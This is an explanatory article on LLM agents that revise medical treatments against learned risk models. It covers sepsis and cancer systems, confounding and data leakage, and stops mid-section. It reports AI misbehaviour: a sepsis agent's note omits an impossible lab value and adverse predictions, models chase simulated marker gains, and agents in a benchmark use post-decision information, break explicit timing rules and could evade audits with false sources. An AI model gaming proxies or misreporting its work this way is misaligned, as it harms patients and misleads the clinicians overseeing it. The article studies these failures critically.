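# LLM agents that revise treatments against a learned risk model: safety risks and human oversight

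## How the loop works

Several research groups have built medical AI systems that combine two models to choose a treatment. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, suggests treatments for a patient. A second model, trained on past patients' records, predicts how this patient would fare under each one. The language model can then use the predictions to revise its suggestions, or a rule uses them to choose among the suggestions. Both arrangements are *propose-and-revise loops*. Published examples from 2025 and 2026 cover intensive care and cancer.

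*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the loop pairs a language model with a predictor. A language model may have learned that a drug raises blood pressure and still fail to estimate what a given dose will do to a given patient over the next few hours. A predictor can make that estimate but cannot interpret a guideline. Combining them creates a new problem. The loop looks for treatments with good predicted outcomes, and a prediction can be good because the treatment is good or because the predictor is wrong. *Model exploitation* occurs when the system chooses an option because its model wrongly ranks it above a better one.

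### One decision in intensive care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They try to keep the mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg or above. They also monitor lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and treat a level above 2 mmol/L as a warning sign. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of oxygen, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs or damage the kidneys.

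SepsisAgent, the system that Wu and colleagues built, recommends doses of both treatments. The authors published a trace of it at work on a 76-year-old man at the moment of his admission to intensive care. He was on no vasopressor. He was breathing pure oxygen, and the oxygen saturation of his blood was still only 91 percent. The agent called its simulator for three doses of fluid and got back these predictions for four hours later:

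| | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Oxygen saturation (%) | Urine over 4 hours (mL) | Platelets (thousand/µL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At admission | 69.8 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 600 | 151 |
| Low fluid | 70.3 | 2.3 | 99.5 | 56 | 59 |
| Medium fluid | 80.7 | 2.8 | 91.3 | 1,719 | 220 |
| Very high fluid | 82.6 | 1.3 | 90.2 | 679 | 181 |

The agent prescribed the very high dose. Its note cites "the most favorable improvement in lactate", along with the rise in pressure.

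A generous first dose is defensible here, since the guideline used in the paper recommends at least 30 mL per kilogram within three hours when tissues are short of blood. But the choice between doses depended on the simulator's numbers, and several of them look wrong. The simulator predicted that within four hours the platelet count would fall by 61 percent on a low dose and rise by 46 percent on a medium one, which is hard to reconcile with physiology. For the medium dose, it gave a mean pressure of 80.7 with upper and lower readings of 104.8 and 38.8, which imply a mean near 61 by the usual bedside formula. After the prescription, the simulated patient had a mean pressure of 77.1 and a lactate of 1.8, although the forecast for that same dose had been 82.6 and 1.3. He also had a liver enzyme reading of −10.7 units per litre, which is impossible because the value can't be negative.

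The agent does not mention the negative enzyme value in its text. Before prescribing, it also does not mention oxygen saturation, which the simulator predicted would be worst under the dose the agent chose. Nobody can tell from the trace whether that dose would have helped or harmed the real man, because the trace follows a simulated patient from the first prescription onwards.

### The parts and their names

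The *patient state* is all the information the system has about the patient at one moment, including vital signs, laboratory values, and past treatment. The *proposer* is the language model, and each treatment it proposes is a *candidate*. The *risk model*, which is trained on patient records to predict an outcome such as death, scores each candidate. A risk model that also predicts the patient's next state under a given treatment is a *patient simulator*, called a clinical world model or a digital twin in some papers. The *revision rule* determines what information returns to the proposer after scoring, how many rounds follow, and when the search stops. Either the language model or a formula then makes the *final choice*.

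A hospital could place a clinician at a *review gate*, where the system cannot proceed until a named person approves, changes or rejects its proposal. The gate's effectiveness depends on how well the clinician resists *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The clinician also needs an *audit trail*, a record that lets someone else reconstruct what the system considered, scored, showed and did, and who approved it.

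As published, SepsisAgent has no step in which a doctor reviews its treatment decisions. A tool called "prescription" executes each decision, and the simulation advances four hours. This is a fair design for an experiment, but the results apply only to the software acting without a doctor's review.

### Inside SepsisAgent

Wu and colleagues took 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital, and kept the window from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. In 6,646 of those stays, the patient died within 90 days. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 42 variables, from age and heart rate to lactate and ventilator use. There are 25 possible treatment actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid, from none to very high, with one of five levels of vasopressor. The levels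 are based on percentiles of the recorded doses, so "very high" means high relative to past practice.

The simulator is a small recurrent neural network, a type of model that takes in a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Write $s_t$ for the patient state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the treatment and $o_t$ for the later outcome. The simulator, $W_\theta$, estimates

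$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state and outcome, given the present state and the treatment. One branch of the network predicts the state four hours on. Another predicts death within 90 days from a 48-hour stretch of states and treatments. Given one patient who died and one who survived, that branch assigns the higher risk to the patient who died about 80 percent of the time.

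At each decision the language model proposes a set of $M$ candidates,

$$C_t = \{a_t^{(1)}, \dots, a_t^{(M)}\},$$

the simulator returns a predicted response to each of them,

$$\hat{y}_t^{(i)} \sim W_\theta(s_t, a_t^{(i)}),$$

and the language model, written $\pi_\phi$, makes the final choice from the state and all the pairs of candidate and response:

$$a_t = \pi_\phi\big(s_t;\ (a_t^{(1)}, \hat{y}_t^{(1)}),\ \dots,\ (a_t^{(M)}, \hat{y}_t^{(M)})\big).$$

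Each call to the simulator covers at most three candidate actions, and the trace shows a limit of three rounds per decision, so the agent can examine up to nine of the 25 actions before it prescribes. The last formula does not require the language model to choose the candidate with the best predictions, or even one it has simulated. The simulator's output in the trace contains no predicted risk of death, and the agent compared blood pressures and lactate levels instead.

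The language model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that Wu and colleagues trained in stages. They first used about 100,000 worked examples, which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote from the records. GPT-4.1's prompt included the doctor's actual decision and instructed it to reason towards that decision without mentioning that it had seen it. The agent therefore learned to explain itself from explanations written by a model that already knew the answer. Wu and colleagues then trained it on about 1,000 longer examples, which included calls to the simulator and ended in the treatment the doctor had given.

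The last stage was reinforcement learning. The agent treated simulated patients repeatedly, and the training procedure strengthened whatever behaviour earned a high reward. For a whole course of treatment $\tau$, made up of $T$ steps, the agent earns

$$R = (r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}) - \lambda_g P_g + R_{\text{out}}.$$

The outcome term $R_{\text{out}}$ is +15 if the simulated patient survives and −15 if he dies. Breaches of the sepsis guideline, $P_g$, cost 10 points. The step-by-step term $r$ covers lactate and SOFA, a score of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24:

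$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA stuck above zero}] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}).$$

If lactate enters in its ordinary units, a rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point worsening on the organ-failure scale. Survival still outweighs both. But between two courses of treatment that the simulated patient survives, the reward strongly favours the one with the lower lactate. Lactate is also the first benefit listed in the agent's note for the 76-year-old's dose.

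### What the score does to the choice

A score can reach the decision as text, as a rule or as a training reward, and on this depends what can overrule it.

When SepsisAgent is in use, its language model receives the risk predictions as text, alongside the guideline and the patient's history. The predictions have no fixed weight, so the language model can discount a strange one or rely on one too heavily. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose language models with the same simulator tended to overtreat to achieve quick simulated gains. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LEON that also uses text, adding past proposals and their scores to each new prompt.

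*Medical World Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MeWM, a system that plans chemoembolisation for liver cancer. In this procedure, a doctor threads a catheter to the tumour, delivers chemotherapy there and blocks the artery that feeds it. GPT-4o lists possible drugs and blocking materials, and a second language model narrows the list by clinical rules. For each combination, an image generator draws several versions of the CT scan after treatment. Another network outlines the tumour in these images, and a survival model turns the scans from before and after treatment into a risk score. A fixed search rule then builds the plan without further input from the language models. At each step it adds the drug or material with the lowest average risk, then replaces the worst of its parallel plans with a copy of the best.

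Ding, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, objected that MeWM never feeds its predictions back into the reasoning about treatment. Their own system, for brain tumours, uses both text and a rule. GPT-4o proposes combinations of drugs and radiation. A network predicts a compressed representation of the MRI scan after treatment, and from that a risk score. The scores return to GPT-4o as text for another round, while other software tries small variations of dose and schedule and discards combinations that break medical rules. After $K$ rounds the winner is

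$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{all}}} \hat{r}(a),$$

the candidate with the lowest predicted risk $\hat{r}$ among all the candidates from all the rounds. A warning about that candidate in GPT-4o's own text would not enter the formula. Ding and colleagues settled on three rounds, because a fourth brought a slight drop in accuracy, which they put down to noise or over-optimisation.

In *best-of-N selection*, the simplest rule, the system draws N candidates and keeps the one that the scoring model ranks highest. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, R-LLMC, that chooses sepsis doses this way before a language model writes the rationale.

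The training reward is the hardest of these uses to see. Before a doctor uses SepsisAgent, the simulator's predictions over thousands of practice courses have already shaped which doses the language model proposes. Switching the simulator off at the bedside would not undo that. Wu and colleagues present this persistence as a strength, since the trained model forecasts deaths and vasopressor needs better than the untrained one even without the simulator. But the simulator's errors could persist in the same way.

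### A score from physics and a score from records

Radiotherapy planning uses a similar loop, but its score comes from a different source. The planner must give a tumour its prescribed dose of radiation while sparing the organs around it. She sets a dose limit for each organ, the planning software works out the beams and computes the dose, and she adjusts the limits and runs it again. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4.1 inside Eclipse, a commercial planning system, at Duke University. At each step the agent received the computed doses, how far each was from its goal, and the history of earlier attempts, then set new limits. In one case it lowered the limit for the jawbone to 58 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). The computed dose stayed near 70 Gy and the software's penalty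 rose, so the agent relaxed the limit.

The authors compared the agent's plans with the approved plans of 20 past head-and-neck patients. They also repeated the runs without a set of hints about how the software responds to its settings. These are averages over the 20 patients:

| | Clinical plans | GPT-4.1 with hints | GPT-4.1 without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose in the plan (Gy) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
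| Conformity around the high-dose target (ideal: 1) | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Spinal cord with margin, highest dose (Gy) | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
| Brainstem, highest dose (Gy) | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Left parotid gland, median dose (Gy) | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Pharynx, median dose (Gy) | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |

With the hints, the plans matched or beat the clinical ones on most organs, but not on the brainstem. Without the hints, the plans looked marginally better on the first two rows but gave the spinal cord over 4 Gy more, exceeding the example patient's 45 Gy limit. Both sets of runs used the same dose calculation, but the agent made different trade-offs between the figures. An agent can therefore reach a worse plan even with a correct score if it focuses on the wrong part of that score.

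Other groups have built similar planners. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* describes GPT-Plan, which its developers evaluated on 12 lung and five cervical cases. In *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called SAGE on 17 past prostate patients. They ran it on local computers so that no patient data went to an outside company. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested four planning systems on cases from 30 patients. The systems submitted a plan for every control case that had a workable solution, but in 24 percent of those plans the dose missed a hard goal that the stored plan had met.

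Still, people can find failures of that kind before treatment starts. Dose follows from the beams and the anatomy by physical laws that also hold for untried plans, so a physicist can recompute or measure it. No planning system, however, computes from physics how much harm a given dose does to a given patient. MeWM and CLARITY allow no such check, because a survival prediction can be tested only after treatment. Their risk scores also come from small datasets, with 338 pairs of scans for MeWM and 203 patients in CLARITY's main dataset. Radiologists mistook about a quarter of MeWM's synthetic tumours for real ones, which shows how realistic the images are but not whether a given drug would have produced that tumour in that patient.

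A learned score is also limited by its records, which contain outcomes only for the treatments that patients received. The treatments given to comparable patients make up the model's *data support*, and predictions outside it are extrapolations. Predictions within it can be distorted by *confounding by indication*. Sicker patients get stronger treatment, so the treatment can look harmful in the records. A physician who looks at one prediction may never encounter these errors, but a loop compares many candidates and keeps those with the best scores, which favours candidates whose scores are better than they should be. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that optimising against a stand-in model can yield treatments that look promising but perform poorly in reality.

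Some systems draw on both sources. In *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a learned dose predictor with adjustments by a language model for 70 past cervical cancer patients. A wrong dose prediction should be easier to catch than a wrong survival score, provided someone computes the final dose in the ordinary way.

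### How close these systems are to patients

These loops are not in routine care, and none of the papers on SepsisAgent, R-LLMC, MeWM, CLARITY or the Duke planner reports a patient who received a treatment because a loop chose it. Wu and colleagues state that SepsisAgent is not for direct clinical deployment and that doctors should supervise any clinical use. The evidence for the sepsis systems comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that nobody used on them. SepsisAgent does better than the recorded clinicians on these estimates, but that does not show that it would do better on a ward.

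MeWM has been tested in conditions closer to a doctor's work than the other systems have. Interventional physicians chose protocols for past patients, first from the scan alone and then with MeWM's suggestion. With the suggestion, their agreement with the protocol each patient had received rose from 49 to 62 on a 100-point scale in the developers' own data, and from 71 to 80 in a public dataset. The test sets were small, roughly 34 and 16 cases based on the paper's description of the data split. The score measures agreement with past practice, so the gain does not show that any patient would have lived longer.

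In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records in July and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They concluded that most work in the field remains retrospective, task-specific or preclinical. In November, Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical AI agents more broadly and found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Funders are still paying for new systems to be built. In September, the University of Vermont announced an award of up to $38 million to build digital twins for treating critically ill patients (*Your AI Twin Could Save Your Life*).

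Pei and colleagues note that risk models that only estimate a danger and leave the treatment to the doctor have moved further into hospital workflows. Among the loops, the one for radiotherapy planning looks closest to clinical use. The Duke agent runs inside software that clinics already own, and an oncologist at the clinic already reviewed and approved the dose distribution of every clinical plan before treatment.

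## Why an accurate risk model can be wrong about a change of treatment

A risk model trained on patient records can be accurate about those records and still be wrong about a change of treatment. The records show what happened under treatments that doctors chose, usually for good reasons, but a propose-and-revise loop uses the model to predict what would happen under treatments they might have chosen instead. The laws of physics hold for a radiotherapy plan that nobody has used before, whereas training on patient records doesn't ensure that a model's predictions hold for an untried treatment.

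### Two different predictions

Let $X$ stand for what the doctor knows about a patient when choosing a treatment, $A$ for the treatment, and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the patient dies. A risk model with no treatment among its inputs estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, the risk of a patient with characteristics $x$ under whatever doctors usually do for such patients. With the treatment as an input, it estimates

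$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x,\ A=a),$$

the death rate among recorded patients who had characteristics $x$ and received treatment $a$. Both formulas describe care as it was. To choose a treatment, the loop needs

$$P(Y(a)=1 \mid X=x),$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment $a$, whether or not the doctor would have chosen it. This is the death rate if everyone with characteristics $x$ received $a$.

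The last two formulas give the same number if, among patients with the same $x$, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare. A randomised trial ensures this by assigning treatment at random. In ordinary records, doctors chose the treatments deliberately, so the formulas can give different numbers.

*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) distinguishes this task, counterfactual prediction, from estimating a treatment effect, which is the difference between two such predictions. A loop that only ranks candidates needs accurate differences. An error that adds the same amount to every candidate's risk would not change the ranking, but the errors described in this section depend on the treatment and can reverse it.

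Doctors already use ordinary risk models to decide about treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of QRISK, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and helps British doctors decide whether to offer a statin. But models like QRISK are not designed to estimate what that risk would be with and without the statin.

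SepsisAgent's simulator estimates $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, which has the same form as the record-based formula. Wu and colleagues treat its outputs as counterfactual predictions of what each dose would do. Their accuracy test can't show whether that is justified, because every patient in it received the treatments their doctors chose.

### When sicker patients get the treatment

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill:

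| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treatment helps both severely and less severely ill patients. Treated patients still die almost twice as often as untreated ones because most of them were severely ill to begin with, a problem known as confounding by indication.

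Now suppose that severity is not among the risk model's inputs. The model learns a risk of 33 percent with treatment and 18 percent without. Both figures are correct for the records, and a test on further patients from the same hospital would confirm them. A loop that minimises predicted risk proposes treatment, gets a score of 33 percent, revises to no treatment, gets 18 percent and stops. It does the same for every patient. Of the next 1,000 patients, 300 die, compared with 255 under the doctors' choices and 225 if everyone had been treated. The language model might have learned that the treatment works, but a rule like CLARITY's, which selects the option with the lowest predicted risk, would still choose no treatment.

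If the records include severity, $S$, an analyst can correct the error by averaging the death rates over the whole population's mix of severe and mild patients:

$$P(Y(a)=1) = \sum_s P(Y=1 \mid A=a,\ S=s)\,P(S=s).$$

This gives $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\%$ for treatment and $0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$ for no treatment, so the ranking is now right.

A rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the records label severity correctly for 80 percent of patients in each group, with random errors. Among patients labelled severe, 38 percent of those treated die, compared with 30 percent of those untreated. Among patients labelled mild, the figures are 22.5 and 12 percent. Treatment still looks harmful under both labels, even though the model now includes recorded severity and would score better on an accuracy test.

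SepsisAgent describes each patient with 42 variables, far more than this example. But if those variables don't capture something that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, it can make treatment look better or worse than it is. For example, treatment can look better than it is because patients who have declined aggressive care get less of it and are more likely to die.

Reversed effects also occur in real models. Sperrin and colleagues note that prediction models commonly show blood-pressure drugs raising the risk of heart disease, when the drugs actually lower it. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people at higher risk, and the model attributes some of that risk to the drugs.

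### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers came close to testing a model with this fault on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, a large study of whether machine learning could predict deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC (the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system, which learned readable rules, had produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

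The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with a history of asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made asthmatics less likely to die.

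The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks. They still decided not to use the networks, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues took records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 11 percent had died, and fitted a model that shows each input's contribution in a separate graph. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the methods they compared. It too learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which they suspect has a similar explanation. An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. However, if nearly all asthmatics received intensive care, the expert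 can't determine from the records how far to raise it. The recurrent network in SepsisAgent's simulator has no separate graph for each input, so a doctor could not find or remove a pattern this way.

### Markers and causes

Asthma misled these models because it was a proxy for the care that patients with asthma went on to receive. Other inputs can mislead an agent that revises treatments because they are signs of the illness, and a treatment can change a sign without changing the illness.

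Research on *algorithmic recourse* has examined this problem closely. Recourse is advice to people whom a model has turned down, for example for a loan, on what to change to succeed next time. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines two possible results of such a change: *gaming*, in which the person's action changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and *improvement*, in which the action makes the true outcome better.

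König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate the difference with a simulated hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts they are free of Covid. The model uses vaccination, which in the simulation prevents infection, and symptoms, which result from it. Symptoms predict infection so well that the model admits everyone without them, vaccinated or not. Standard recourse methods look for the change that reverses the decision with the least effort, which here is suppressing the symptoms, for example with cough drops. This gets visitors admitted without changing whether they are infected. For these visitors, the model's accuracy drops from about 95 percent to about 5 percent.

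The paper also reports a larger simulation with seven variables, based on a real Covid screening model. The standard method got every rejected person accepted but didn't improve anyone's condition. The paper's own method looks for actions that change the outcome itself. With a target of 95 percent, it achieved improvement and acceptance in 95 percent of cases, but required more than three times as much effort.

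A treatment loop proposes real treatments, but it can still choose one for its effect on a marker. SepsisAgent compares predicted blood pressure and lactate, and its training directly rewards lower lactate. A vasopressor can raise mean blood pressure to its target without increasing blood flow to the organs, in which case the reading would improve more than the patient's condition.

### Information from after the decision

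Some markers do not exist yet when the doctor has to decide. A patient's length of stay and the procedures performed help to "predict" death in hospital because they partly reflect how the illness went, but nobody knows them on admission. Statisticians call the use of such information in a model *leakage*.

AI agents can now build risk models with little human help. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents use information that becomes available only after the time of prediction. Each agent had to build a model of death in hospital and could choose its own inputs, some of which contained such information. The study used simulated admissions, 430,731 real ones from MIMIC-IV and 1.79 million from 12 Chinese hospitals, and audited the models with six automatic checks. A model fails outright if patients overlap between the training and test data or if an input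 was unavailable at prediction time. The other four checks cover *calibration* (whether predicted risks match actual death rates), results at each hospital, unfamiliar cases, and whether acting on the predictions would beat treating everyone or no one.

The main experiment with commercial language models used the simulated admissions. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent chose leaking inputs:

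| Instruction to the agent | DeepSeek-chat (August) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | GPT-6-astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission, using nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also expect an audit for leakage | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Revise after feedback from the checks | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

The September models obeyed the rule about timing whenever they were given it, and leaked every time the rule was missing. The August runs suggest that some older models would break even an explicit rule, but the authors no longer have the full logs of those runs. Claude Fable 5.1, tested in a chat, did not leak, with or without the rule.

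The same fault occurs without a language model. A simple procedure that adds whichever input most improves the score chose every leaking input in all ten of its runs. In the MIMIC-IV data, leakage raised the AUC by only 0.07, so someone who looked only at that measure could easily miss the problem. Leakage raised another accuracy measure, which is more sensitive when deaths are rare, by 0.38.

Bao and colleagues found that a fixed program can catch these leaks by tracing where each input came from and when it was recorded. The program still caught the leaks after the inputs were renamed, which defeated a filter that looked for suspicious names. An agent could still evade the program by declaring a false source, and independent experts have not yet validated the six checks.

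These agents built risk models and did not choose treatments. But if a loop that revises treatments relied on a leaking model, some of the model's inputs would not yet be available at the bedside, and the loop would have to leave them blank or guess them. An accuracy test with those inputs filled in would not show how well the model performs without them.

### Treatments that the records do not cover

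Even a model with the right inputs needs examples of the treatments it compares. For every kind of patient $x$ and every candidate $a$, some such patients must have received that treatment:

$$P(A=a \mid X=x) > 0.$$

Statisticians call this condition *positivity* or *overlap*. Where it fails, the model has no data support and must extrapolate.

If the doctors in the worked example had treated all 500 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and a model would have to infer their risk of death from the mild group. A model built on the assumption that treatment lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in both groups would predict that 45 percent of untreated severe patients would die, while one built on the assumption that treatment changes the odds of death by the same factor would predict 58 percent. Both models would fit the records perfectly,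 so the records could not show which prediction was closer to the example's true figure of 50 percent.

Gaps like this can be easy to overlook. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The graph for heart rate still continued across this range.

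One reason Wu and colleagues give for building a simulator is that systems that learn treatment rules directly from records have limited ability to reason about treatments the records cover poorly. But their simulator learned from the same kind of records. It may carry over regularities from one group of patients to another, such as the usual effect of fluid on blood pressure, and whether these hold for a rarely treated group can't be checked from the records. Yao and colleagues add that clinical studies enrol too few people from some populations, and that a hospital may use a model trained on patients from elsewhere.

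Risk models vary in how accurate they are for unfamiliar patients. Bao and colleagues tested models on a simulated hospital where 17 percent of cases had diagnosis codes missing from the training data. For those cases the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. In the 12 real hospitals, however, the AUC for such cases stayed between 0.84 and 0.96. An unfamiliar code is therefore a reason to check a prediction, but it does not prove the prediction wrong. These tests covered unfamiliar patients under usual care. Unfamiliar treatments are harder to test because there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that estimates made from records can fail catastrophically when a model extrapolates to such treatments. A search over many candidate treatments can lead the model to do this.

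### When advice changes the records

Once doctors follow a model's advice, the results become part of the records the hospital uses to judge the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can look accurate when judged this way.

One paper describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help.

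In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months with radiotherapy, and 20 would without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 would survive either way. When everyone received radiotherapy, 110 of the 200 patients survived, but only 90 do under the new policy. The model's AUC still rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

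Conversely, if a hospital that treated nobody starts treating the patients a model marks as high-risk, and the treatment works, many of them survive and the model looks less accurate. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration is just as hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the change did not affect outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. They also argue that the monitoring proposed by American and European regulators focuses too much on predictive performance and should track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

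Retraining on the new records may not help. In the earlier example, the loop stopped all treatment because its model did not include severity. The model predicted that 18 percent of patients would die and 30 percent did, so a calibration check would reveal a problem. But if the hospital adds the 1,000 new patients to the old records and retrains, the death rate among the untreated becomes 390 in 1,500, or 26 percent. That is still below the 33 percent rate among the treated, so the loop keeps recommending no treatment. If the hospital discards the old records instead, the retrained model will have no data on treated patients.

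Recourse researchers have studied the effects of retraining. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose model favours job applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Rejected applicants can earn the degree or run a tool that posts automatic updates. If many choose the tool, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the advice no longer works. The paper recommends advising people to act only on causes of the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves for simple linear models that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the advice. In its experiments on credit data, models that accounted for cause and effect gave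 people less incentive to game them.

### What causal methods and trials can repair

A randomised trial would have avoided the error in the worked example even if nobody had recorded severity. Random assignment would have spread the severe patients evenly between the two groups, so death rates would have been close to 22.5 percent with treatment and 30 percent without.

One way to use such a result is to put it into the risk model. In the simplest version that Sperrin and colleagues describe, the model learns a patient's baseline risk from records but takes the effect of treatment from trials:

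$$g\big(P(Y(a)=1 \mid X=x)\big) = b(x) + \beta a.$$

Here $b(x)$ is the part learned from records, $a$ is 1 with treatment and 0 without, and $\beta$ is the fixed treatment effect. The function $g$ converts the risk to a scale on which effects add, such as the log odds. The method assumes that the effect found in the trial holds for the hospital's patients and that no unmeasured factor confounds the estimates. The effect must also come from an analysis that adjusted for the same patient characteristics as the model, because adjusting for different characteristics can change an odds ratio even without confounding.

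Using the model repeatedly creates a further error. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after he starts a drug. At the next visit the model lowers its estimate of his risk once for taking the drug and again for the better reading, although the drug caused that reading. Sperrin and colleagues correct this by continuing to enter the untreated value, 140. In records of 4 million people in Britain, this removed the inconsistency between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. A sepsis loop that reassesses a patient every four hours could make the same mistake many times in one stay.

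One way to compare many treatments, including changes in diet and exercise, is to model each one through its effects on risk factors such as blood pressure. This assumes that the model correctly represents which factors cause which, and that two treatments with the same effect on a risk factor have the same effect on the outcome through that factor. The second assumption may be reasonable for blood-pressure drugs taken over ten years. It is more doubtful in septic shock, where fluid and vasopressors can produce the same pressure by different means.

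Sepsis also has less trial evidence that can be built into a model. SepsisAgent chooses among 25 combinations of doses for a patient whose condition changes by the hour, while a trial typically compares two or three strategies. The effects of most combinations therefore have to be estimated from patient records. The methods for doing this require positivity and a record of every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, whose recourse method relies on similar assumptions, acknowledge that complete causal maps are rarely available and that it is difficult to test whether hidden common causes exist.

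If a hospital gives an intervention only to patients above a certain risk score, it can estimate the intervention's effect at that level of risk by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below, who should be much alike. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this comparison to models that the hospital updates over time. The method calculates the scores a patient would have had under the models used for earlier patients, then estimates the effect from earlier patients with similar scores. The estimate applies only near the threshold, and a loop that picks one of 25 doses has no single threshold to use.

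Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Some doctors, chosen at random, get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. The trial doesn't require a causal map, and its results include the effect of doctors ignoring or misusing the model's advice.

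## How repeated search magnifies the model's errors

A risk model that is wrong by a point or two does little harm when a doctor consults it once about a treatment she already had in mind. A propose-and-revise loop consults the model many times and keeps the treatment with the lowest predicted risk. The more candidates it compares, the more the model is likely to underestimate the risk of the one it keeps. This happens even when the errors are random and don't come from confounding or gaps in the records.

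### Picking a winner by luck

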